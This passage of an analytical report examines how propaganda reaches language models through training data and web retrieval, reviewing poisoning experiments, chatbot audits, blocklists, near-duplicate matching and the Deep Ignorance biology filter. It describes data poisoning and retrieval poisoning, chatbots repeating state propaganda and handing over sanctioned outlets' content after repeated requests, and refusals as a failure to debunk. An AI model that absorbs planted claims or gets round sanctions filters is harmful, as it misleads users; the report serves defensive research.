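| 0.01% | 90% | +9.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.001% | 99% | +3.0 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

In the larger model, removing 90% of the promotional text made almost no difference before chat training. Removing 99% still left more than half of the effect.

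The larger model seems harder to protect mainly because it trained on 20 times as much text, so the same percentage contained 20 times as much promotion. The number of promotional tokens predicts the effect much better than the percentage does. About 260,000 promotional tokens moved the small model by 9.5 points, and 520,000 moved the large one by 11.2. Beyond roughly 2.5 million tokens, the effect levelled off at just under 20 points in both models. This suggests that Souly and colleagues' main finding, that the absolute amount matters more than the percentage, also applies to simple preferences.

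Chat training removed most of the effect in the larger model, leaving 2 or 3 points regardless of how much promotional text was in its training data. Waight and colleagues, however, still found a strong effect after chat training, possibly in part because their chat training was in English and their test questions were in Chinese.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that belief in false facts also levels off as the number of training documents grows. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model believed 8% of them with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Cutting the documents per fact from 500 to 100 would therefore reduce belief by 4 percentage points, while cutting them from 100 to one would reduce it by 20.

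A blocklist that removes half of the documents behind a widespread story may achieve very little, because a model can still learn the story from the other half. Removing the last few documents matters most, but these are likely to be copies and retellings on unlisted sites. If a story appears on only a handful of pages, even a modest blocklist could have a substantial effect.

#### Competition from true documents

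These two experiments varied only the amount of unwanted text, but models also learn from documents that contradict it. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes training existing models further on mixtures of true and false statements. The models gave the false answer more often as the proportion of false statements rose. When at least 90% of the statements were false, models of every size gave the false answer more than 55% of the time. Individual beliefs tended to flip abruptly.

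If proportions matter, the same leftover pages can be harmless on one subject and harmful on another. Suppose *F* pages make a false claim, *T* pages give the correct account, and a blocklist has coverage *c* and removes no correct pages. The false share of what remains is:

*F*(1 − *c*) / (*F*(1 − *c*) + *T*)

| False pages | Correct pages | False share before | False share after 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
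| 40,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 40,000 | 100 | 99.8% | 80% |

The second row shows a data void. The blocklist removes as many pages as in the first row, but most of the remaining training data on the subject is still false. Adding reliable pages would help more here than improving the list. Over-blocking makes the problem worse because each correct page the blocklist removes reduces *T*.

Models may also be more likely to repeat propaganda than ordinary mistakes. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. This can be partly because the errors differ from one another. Suppose half of the answers to a question are correct and the other half are split evenly among five errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and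 each error 0.1. If the wrong half instead comes from a coordinated network that repeats the same false story, the model gives that story a probability close to 0.5, about as high as the correct answer.

#### Testing more than direct questions

A developer who asks a model directly about false claims from leftover pages can overestimate how much those claims influence it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capital, with 1,000 statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the wrong capital at least 95.8% of the time. In a game where a fixed rule picked a capital from a model's yes-or-no answers, the same training led to the wrong capital being picked only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often.

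Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The trained models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

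The posts made up 1.76% of that training, a far larger share than any Pravda story has of a web dataset, so the rates don't apply to web datasets. A developer can still use the method to compare models trained with and without a blocklist, by asking them for summaries and briefings on the subjects that blocked sites cover and having people check the claims.

Correcting a model after training may not fully replace filtering its training data. Tian and Rizoiu took models trained on wrong capitals and trained them further on the right ones. The models again preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they won only 10.8% of the games, no better than chance. Models never trained on the wrong capitals won 88.4% after the same correction. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, which is closer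 to what happens on the web.

### When a model retrieves state media

Li and colleagues also tested how retrieving articles from WorldStateMedia affects a model's answers. They used 720 questions in several languages about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered with state media articles, with Wikipedia articles or with no retrieved articles.

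Accuracy was measured by agreement with Wikipedia. State media reduced it in 8 of 16 combinations of model and article selection, raised it in 2 and made little difference in the other 6. Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, but they had an advantage because Wikipedia was also the answer key.

The choice of articles affected how much a model's answers differed between languages. The answers differed most when a question in Russian retrieved articles only from Russian outlets and a question in Ukrainian only from Ukrainian ones, especially when these were the outlets' English articles for foreign readers. When every question drew on outlets from all the countries claiming the territory, the answers were more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia.

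The first version in Li and colleagues' study resembles what happens when a blocklist covers one country's state media but not its rival's, though they did not test a blocklist. For example, a developer who blocks Russian outlets for questions about Crimea leaves Ukrainian state media in the results. That may be justified if the Russian outlets publish more falsehoods, but the answers will lean towards the Ukrainian side unless the search also finds independent sources.

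## What a blocklist changes in answers drawn from web search

A retrieval blocklist can keep nearly every listed site out of the search results and still change the answers little. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) found this when it tested an exclusion list in October 2026, but its sample was too small to be conclusive.

### GDI's exclusion list

GDI picked claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover, and turned them into questions for two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia's defence ministry announced the capture in July 2026, but according to GDI it never happened.

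Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Both repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, including some that went on to dispute it. The last two rows below are calculated from GDI's percentages.

| | Claude | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of these, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of these, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
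| Of these, passed no judgement | 12% | 32% |
| Presented it as true, as a share of all answers | 20% | 34% |

GDI never saw Mistral read the Russian state outlets TASS, RT or Sputnik, whereas Claude did read them. Not reading the best-known state outlets evidently did not protect Mistral.

GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 matched answers with and without it.

| | Without the list | With the list |
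|---|---|---|
| A listed site appeared in the search results | 30 of 34 | 1 of 34 |
| The answer agreed with the claim | 10 of 34 | 13 of 34 |

GDI gives the second pair only as "10 vs. 13", so the table assumes the same order as for the first pair. In either order, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. If the list changed just three answers, and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time (2 × 1/2³). A net difference of three from more changes, such as six one way and three the other, would be even less surprising.

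The test also does not rule out a large effect. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement that runs from a fall of about 14 percentage points to a rise of about 31. The list may therefore have nearly halved the number of agreeing answers or doubled it. With the order reversed, the interval runs from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 14. A study would need about 120 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%.

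If the assumed order is right, the result is hard to reconcile with a list that removes almost all agreement. GDI itself calls exclusion lists a partial solution.

### Why the answers might not change

The Demos study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian group, examined what the study's lead author calls retrieval poisoning, the manipulation of the web pages that a model finds when it searches. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, distinguishes this from attacks on training data because it works on the live web "without touching the model at all". Blocking the offending domain when someone asks a question might not stop it, for several reasons.

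Other sites may carry the same claim as a blocked site. In *Talking points*, an ISD study, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that ChatGPT cited an RT article through a repost on azerbaycan.com in answers to questions in three languages. According to Miller, the models in the Demos study cited the foundation's material through 437 unique links across a group of sites that reinforced one another. Blocking the foundation's own domain would have stopped only the links to that domain.

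NewsGuard saw something similar in May 2025. In *AI and Data Voids*, NewsGuard editor Sadeghi (2025) reports that some chatbots no longer cited Pravda domains but still repeated false Russian claims, citing other propaganda sites instead. Sadeghi gives no figures, and the chatbots may have stopped citing Pravda for reasons other than a blocklist.

The data void may also remain, as it can in training data, because a blocklist adds no pages that refute the claim. Sadeghi describes a false story that Russia had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen in Ukraine. No such instructor existed, so a search could find no earlier reporting about him.

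The model may have learned the claim in training. This is unlikely for Volnoye, because the announcement was only weeks old when GDI asked about it, but it is plausible for older stories such as the one about American biological laboratories.

A false claim can also come from the user's question. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard and asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot that was asked rejected the premise. But the attack was widely reported, and a model that finds nothing on a subject has less evidence for rejecting a false premise.

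Blocking a source can hide where a claim comes from. Claude's answer about Volnoye noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. With Sputnik and TASS blocked, Claude could not have noticed this, and a copy on an unlisted site might have looked like an independent report. A blocklist could therefore make agreement more common, although GDI's figures are far too small to show that it did.

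A developer can test these explanations separately, and it is worth doing so because they call for different remedies.

| Possible explanation | How to test it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted sites carry the claim | Read the pages that the search returns with the list on | More entries, or a filter that looks for the claim |
| The data void remains | Add a reliable page that refutes the claim | More reliable pages, or an answer that admits the gap |
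| The model learned the claim in training | Ask with search switched off | Changes to the training data or further training |
| The question suggests the answer | Ask the same kind of question about an invented event | Training the model to challenge false premises |
| Blocking hides the claim's origin | Compare removing the pages with labelling them | Labels |

### How often chatbots repeat propaganda

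Audits of chatbots differ widely on how much a blocklist could fix. In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, a third of 450 answers repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network. Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site.

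Maristany de las Casas put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages and checked the answers for citations of any source attributable to the Russian state, including official channels, state media and covert operations. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited such a source, but only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

Of the 3,000 answers collected in the Demos study, 16.6% served the foundation's purposes by endorsing its claims or treating them as a legitimate part of the debate. Nilsson-Julien reports that another 30.9% addressed the subject without revealing that a sanctioned source was involved, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

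| Audit | Answers | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | Repeats a false claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Confirms a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Cites a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Miller (Demos), 2026 | 3,000 | Endorses the foundation's claims or treats them as legitimate | 17% |
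| NPR, July 2026 | 180 | Falls short of a full debunk | about 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Repeats a contested claim, even to dispute it | about 70% |

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots directly for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that those three chatbots supplied summaries, links and verbatim excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. According to Euronews, they sometimes did so even after finding pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused.

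This test shows that users can get sanctioned material if they ask for it, but not how often it appears when they don't. Source blocklists are best suited to blocking such requests, because the user names the outlet and wants its own pages, but the list has to cover page fetching as well as search.

#### Prompts and coding

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the prompts researchers used. NewsGuard tested each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from a simulated user trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. A third of the answers it collected were therefore responses to requests for misinformation.

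Maristany de las Casas found state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to prompts that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. For the same chatbots, a study that used only the last type of prompt would report more than twice the rate of one that used only neutral questions.

Coding, the rules for sorting answers into categories, matters as much. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caution attached. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether the answer confirmed the claim, so a chatbot that described "conflicting reports" could pass. Non-responses can shift the result too. NewsGuard's 450 answers can produce three quite different headlines:

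- 12% linked to a Pravda article containing the false claim.
- 34% repeated the claim.
- 52% failed to debunk it, if the 18% of non-responses count as failures.

The two audits found fairly similar citation rates, 12% and 8%. They differ much more on how often the answers endorsed the claims, the result that prompts and coding influence most. The choice of chatbots also contributes to the difference, because NewsGuard tested six that Alyukov and colleagues did not.

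Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing false claims that chatbots repeated with claims that the chatbots flagged as disinformation. The first criticism is fair, since nobody else can rerun the audit. The second doesn't quite match NewsGuard's stated rules, which count an answer as a debunk if it identifies the claim as misinformation. The rules are strict about answers that merely urge caution. NewsGuard's commercial interest is also relevant, because it launched a paid service for AI developers four days after the audit (NewsGuard, 2025).

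The average in the other audit was low, but some chatbots did much worse. Copilot gave nearly all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda. It gave 104 answers in total, so it cited the network in almost a third of them, and the 8% average is a poor guide for a company that uses Copilot. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim.

Someone testing a blocklist should report separately how often listed sites appear in the search results, how often answers cite them, and how often answers present a false claim as true. A blocklist can lower the first two rates without lowering the third.

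### How much data voids explain

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of data voids, not because the network has "groomed" the models by flooding the web. They base this on a comparison of different types of prompt, using 13 prompts that each produced 32 answers.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
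| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure details found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The network's sites appeared only for prompts on which reputable sources had little information. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if the network had broad influence over the models, its sites would appear for all types of prompt.

Other audits support this. Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which the world's press had covered extensively, all except the Chinese DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard audit, found that chatbots repeated pro-China false claims about Taiwan 35% of the time and those about the West 20% of the time. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report less on local news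 in Taiwan.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together. An operation that invents a pilot, for example, also creates a void around his name, because nobody has written about him before. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void on purpose, but doubt that the Pravda network does, because it translates everything its sources publish rather than focusing on obscure subjects. The operators' intentions matter less to a developer choosing a filter than what a search returns.

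The results of a much larger study fit the data-void explanation less well. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. If a shortage of text were the main cause, one would expect these sources to appear more often in Latvian answers than in English ones. They also appeared most often in answers on well-documented topics.

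The two findings can both be right. In the Latvian study, the answers were generally factual even when they cited hostile sources. A chatbot can be correct when it cites TASS for what the Russian government said. In a data void, the same source may provide the only account of an event that never happened. A blocklist would reduce citations of such sources in both cases, but it could prevent a false answer only in the second, where the model may have no better source to use.

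The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the hostile citations in the Latvian study. Most of the rest were openly Russian state media and institutions, which are easy to put on a blocklist. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase before the election and attributed the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, not to a coordinated campaign.

### The companies' replies

Some companies objected to the researchers' methods. Google told NPR that the queries were "rare" and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. OpenAI said that Demos had used a model available only to developers, not the public ChatGPT. Mistral likewise said that Demos had tested its raw model, not its finished product, Vibe Work.

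Google has a point, since all of these audits used questions chosen because propaganda exists on the subject, and so none can estimate how often ordinary users see it. Alyukov and colleagues also think that users rarely will, because someone has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. But a developer testing whether a blocklist works needs difficult questions, because easy ones would get good answers with or without it.

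A finished product may include filters, such as a blocklist, that the raw model lacks, so testing the raw model can show how much filtering is needed but not whether the product's filtering works.

Mistral told Lin and Blachez that Vibe uses vetted websites, "with untrustworthy domains blacklisted". Vibe still repeated pro-China false claims in 38% of its answers to neutral and leading questions, or about 5 of 20 answers in English and 10 of 20 in Mandarin. In one of the Mandarin answers, Vibe cited Xinhua, China's state news agency, for the false claim that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Either Xinhua was not on Mistral's list or the list did not stop it. Outsiders don't know which sites Mistral blocks, so they can't tell whether better entries would help.

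Other replies described safeguards in general terms. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources have a particular viewpoint. Meta mentioned training data filtering and safety training. After the test by Reporters Without Borders, OpenAI said it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at them. xAI, which makes Grok, did not reply to Nilsson-Julien, and its successor, SpaceXAI, did not reply to NPR. None of the companies' statements included data on how a blocklist changes answers.

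### What to check in an audit

#### Pages that the model read but did not cite

In GDI's test, Claude searched the web in two ways, and only one produced citations. GDI therefore had to infer Claude's sources from the text of its answers. An audit that counted only links would have missed some of those sources.

A model may not use everything a search returns. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, which compares chatbots' answers across languages, stores the search results that accompany each answer but warns that they don't prove the model read or used a page. In GDI's test, Claude read more high-risk sites than Mistral but based its answers on fewer state-linked ones. Ideally, an auditor would save and compare the search results, the pages opened, the citations and the final text.

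#### Where the exclusion takes effect

A vendor's exclusion setting may act before or after the search. Suppose a search returns ten results and eight are from listed sites. If the search engine receives the list with the query, it can leave those sites out and fill all ten places with lower-ranked results. If the tool instead removes the listed sites after the search, the model gets only two results.

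Both methods keep listed sites out of the results, but the answers may differ. Ten unlisted pages could include good reporting that the listed sites had outranked, or they could include more copies. Two pages may be too few to include a correction, though an answer based on them might also be more likely to include a warning that little was found. An auditor can usually tell which method a tool uses by counting the results for the same query with and without the list. If the number drops by about as many as the listed sites had supplied, the tool is probably removing them after the search.

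Any listed site that still gets through, as one did in GDI's 34 answers, is also worth tracing. The cause might be a missing subdomain, a redirect or a page that the model fetched without searching.

#### Language

Policy Genome found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. An auditor who tested a blocklist of these media only on the English questions would have found nothing for it to remove.

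Language made much less difference in the study by Maristany de las Casas, which used English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Between 9 and 12 of the 60 answers in each language had state-attributed sources. The difference is probably greatest between languages in which a state dominates much of the media and other languages.

The list also needs checking in each language. Lin and Blachez found Sputnik's Chinese sites nine times in Mandarin answers, while no Sputnik site appeared in the English ones. A list that included only Sputnik's English domain could miss all nine. Lin and Blachez also found Copilot citing AmigoNews.net, an English-language site from a network of 13 sites that VIGINUM has linked to Chinese state media employees. That site would be easy to block if the list's compilers followed research on China as well as Russia.

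#### Repeated runs

GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got a different answer each time. Some answers stated that Russia had taken the village, some attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry with or without a caution, and at least one stated that there was no evidence for it. With this much variation, comparing one answer without a blocklist to one with it could make the list appear to work or backfire by chance.

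This variation can be large enough to hide the effect of a list. Suppose that, for every question, a model agrees with a false claim in 30% of its answers. Two answers to the same question would then differ on whether they agree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so about 14 of 34 pairs would differ even if nothing changed between runs. Real models are often more consistent. Alyukov and colleagues found that repeated answers differed on whether they supported a false claim 17% of the time for Gemini and only 3–4% for the other three chatbots. A sensible control is to run the system twice without the list and count how many answers change.

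Repeating a question gives a better estimate of how a blocklist performs on that question, but the list could perform quite differently on others. The 416 answers from Alyukov and colleagues cover only 13 prompts, and NewsGuard's 450 cover 15 claims. An auditor with time to collect 240 answers with the list and 240 without would usually learn more by asking 80 questions three times in each condition than by asking 10 questions 24 times.

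### Warning about a source instead of removing it

A developer can use the same list of sites to label each page, for example as "Russian state media, under EU sanctions", before the model reads it. GDI sees no problem in citing a state-aligned or even sanctioned site if the answer names the source and puts its claims in context. Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbot providers either block Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly and explain who owns them.

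Labeling a source keeps information that blocking it would remove. In NPR's test, ChatGPT said that the figures for the Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. The user learns more from that than from an answer based only on the pages left after filtering. But labels, like blocklists, don't cover copies on unlisted sites.

Models do not reliably supply such warnings themselves. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, and four of those used the sites to support false claims. Of the other 30, only one explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the network's stories as one side of conflicting reports. In the Latvian study, assistants rarely identified hostile sources as state-affiliated.

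The position of a warning also matters. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI did say it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. NPR accounts for this in its coding by checking whether an answer challenges the false claim at the beginning.

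A warning can also apply to a query instead of a source. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines show warning banners for queries that fall into data voids and pass these warnings on to chatbots. This could help even when every page comes from an unlisted site. But search engines already use such banners inconsistently, and they have to recognise a data void before they can warn about it. None of these audits compared labels with removal, so it is unclear which produces more accurate answers.

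### Declining to answer

A chatbot can also avoid repeating a false claim by not answering. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that in NewsGuard's August 2024 audit, chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions and gave false information in 18% of their answers. A year later, with access to the live web, they declined none and gave false information in 35%.

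If all the other answers were correct, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%, so the chatbots gave 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones per hundred questions. On those figures, declining to answer was better if a false answer did at least as much harm as a correct one did good. The comparison is rough because the claims and the chatbots changed during the year.

A chatbot can also fail to debunk a false claim by refusing to discuss it. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. NewsGuard counts those refusals as failures, and a user checking a rumour probably would too.

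A narrower policy is to decline to answer only when the search finds no reliable source on the claim, and to tell the user so. One of Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye did roughly this. It said that the available sources contained no evidence of a Russian takeover, and that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the front, did not list the village among recent captures. That omission is useful evidence because the institute would probably have reported a capture. Missing coverage is much weaker evidence against a claim about a village council meeting or a small protest, because such events may go unreported even when they happen.

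Microsoft seems to have taken a blunter approach with Bing. After NPR told the company which queries had produced bad AI summaries, those queries stopped producing any summary. That removes the false answer, but users still see the ordinary search results, and the fix covers only queries that somebody has reported.

The law may decide whether developers must block sanctioned outlets or can label them instead. Maristany de las Casas asks the European Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a banned outlet, and Reporters Without Borders wants the Commission to open proceedings against the companies. Until the rules are clear, a cautious developer could block sanctioned domains for users in the EU and label other state-controlled sources. The developer could also use repeated runs to check that blocking doesn't worsen answers about those outlets' claims.

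## Filtering documents by their content

A content filter classifies each document by its text, so it can remove an RT article from a ministry's blog and leave the posts about candlemaking. It also works on text without a usable address, which includes a quarter of the Chinese documents in CulturaX.

### Matching known texts

Near-duplicate matching searches an entire dataset for copies of texts that a developer already has, such as every article from the sites on the blocklist. It compares short runs of words because different articles on the same subject share many individual words but few phrases.

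Suppose example.com, the invented propaganda site, publishes this sentence:

> The government of Norland has secretly sold the national grain reserve to pay for weapons

An unlisted site publishes it with one word changed:

> The government of Norland has quietly sold the national grain reserve to pay for weapons

Each sentence has 15 words and therefore 11 overlapping runs of five words. The first run is "The government of Norland has", the second starts at "government", and so on. The changed word falls within five of the runs, so the sentences have the other six in common. A standard similarity score divides the shared runs by all the distinct runs in the two texts:

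6 / (11 + 11 − 6) = 6/16 ≈ 0.38

A few more changes bring the score close to zero.

| Version on the unlisted site | Shared runs | Distinct runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy | 11 | 11 | 1.00 |
| "quietly" for "secretly" | 6 | 16 | 0.38 |
| The same, with "stockpile" for "reserve" | 1 | 21 | 0.05 |
| "Officials in Norland quietly sold off emergency grain stocks to fund an arms deal" | 0 | 21 | 0.00 |
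| "Le gouvernement du Norland a vendu en secret la réserve nationale de céréales pour acheter des armes" | 0 | 24 | 0.00 |

The same is true of longer articles. If software replaces a share *q* of the words at random, a run of five words stays intact with probability *s* = (1 − *q*)<sup>5</sup>, and the expected score is roughly *s*/(2 − *s*). Replacing one word in ten gives a score of 0.42, and replacing one in five gives 0.20. The software that turned "classified materials" into "delicate supplies" on the fake Little Rock site could therefore get an article past a strict matcher without anyone rewriting it by hand.

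Matching shorter runs of words makes it easier to recognize a text that has been edited. With runs of three words, the version with two changed words scores 0.37 instead of 0.05. But unrelated articles also share more three-word runs, so the matcher produces more false positives. No run length helps with translations. A developer can add translated articles to the known texts, and CheckFirst's Pravda dataset already covers 47 languages, but another translator would choose different words.

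The score also falls when a page contains a lot of other text, which is why Schafer and colleagues accepted fairly low scores. If an article with 300 runs appears in full on a page with 2,700 others, the score is 300/3,000, or 0.1. A better measure in this example is the share of the known article's runs that appear on the page, which is 100%.

Comparing every document in a large dataset with every known text would take too long, so developers compare short summaries called signatures. Jin and colleagues computed theirs with 128 hash functions, each of which turns any run of five words into a number that looks random. For each function, the signature keeps only the lowest number that the document's runs produce. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals their similarity score, because each distinct run is equally likely to have produced it. The share of the 128 numbers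 that match therefore estimates the score, with a standard error of at most 0.04. An index then groups documents whose signatures partly match, and the software compares only documents in the same group.

Jin and colleagues used this method for deduplication, which removed 90.2% of their documents. They report that RefinedWeb's deduplication, which combined two methods, removed about 50%, and they attribute the difference to their own stricter approach. Deduplication leaves one copy of each text, even if it is propaganda, while matching against known texts removes every copy. The order of the two steps matters little.

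Developers need to compile the collection of known texts as carefully as a list of domains. If a listed site has reprinted a Reuters report, the matcher will also delete every newspaper's copy of that report. A developer can reduce this risk by excluding from the collection any text that first appeared on a reputable site.

### Keywords and classifiers for hazardous biology

Unlike matching, keyword filters and trained classifiers can find a text that nobody has collected, because they detect signs of a subject instead of a particular document. A keyword filter flags documents that contain certain terms. To build a classifier, developers train a model on examples of wanted and unwanted documents to estimate the probability that a new document is unwanted. They then choose the probability above which the filter removes a document.

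O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons, and used knowledge that is harmless in itself as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

Their keyword list came from 15,231 scientific papers that experts labelled as relevant. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted specialist terms from the papers and checked each term's relevance. The researchers then compared the relevant papers with other biology papers and kept 6,178 terms that appeared mainly or fairly often in the relevant ones. Any document with at least two of these terms went on to the classifier. The other 91.58% of the pretraining documents stayed in the data without further checks.

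The classifier was a small language model trained on 198,184 documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts could appear on the web in other forms, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added web pages labelled by Llama. The classifier read long documents in pieces and removed a document if any piece scored above 0.0105, or about 1%. This low threshold shows that the researchers preferred removing too many documents to missing some.

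#### How accurate the filters were

O'Brien and colleagues measured the keyword list's recall, or coverage, and its precision, the share of flagged documents that are unwanted. On labelled scientific documents, recall was 98% and precision was 58%. When the test also included web pages labelled by Llama, recall stayed at 98% but precision fell to 44%, so more than half of the flagged documents were wanted. They don't report either measure for the classifier.

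They also did not measure either filter's accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. Precision could be lower there, because over a third of the test documents were unwanted, a much larger share than one would expect on the web. But it could also be higher, because the wanted documents in the test were unusually hard to tell apart from the unwanted ones. Many were biology papers or web pages that the keyword list had already flagged.

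The keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, about 35 million of 410 million. Combined with a classifier at a threshold of 0.5, it removed 0.94%. If the classifier is roughly right at that threshold, about eight in nine of the documents that the keyword list alone removes are wanted.

#### What the models knew afterwards

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. In the final phase, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of the documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%.

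The researchers tested hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test and a completion test. From the multiple-choice test, they left out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without being shown the question. In the completion test, the model was never shown the four answers together, and the researchers checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test. They measured general knowledge and reasoning as the average score on four other tests.

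| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, completion | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the completion test, filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, reducing it from 18 points to between 9 and 10. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would make the completion test the better measure.

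Filtering did little harm to general performance. The apparent improvement in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the group that led the research, concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That may be true of average scores, but these tests could easily miss a loss of knowledge about a narrow subject. The researchers also released a model trained with the 0.5 threshold but left it out of their main tests, so it is unclear whether removing less than 1% of the documents would have been enough.

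The effect was also hard to reverse. After further training on about 300 million tokens from papers on the filtered subject, the filtered models still showed less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but smaller effect at Anthropic. The researchers used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline and preserved useful capabilities.

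#### What the filters removed by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues examined samples of the documents that the keyword list and classifier had together removed. Many were medical and virology papers, as intended. But the filters also removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Most of the removed pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, also seemed to have been removed by mistake.

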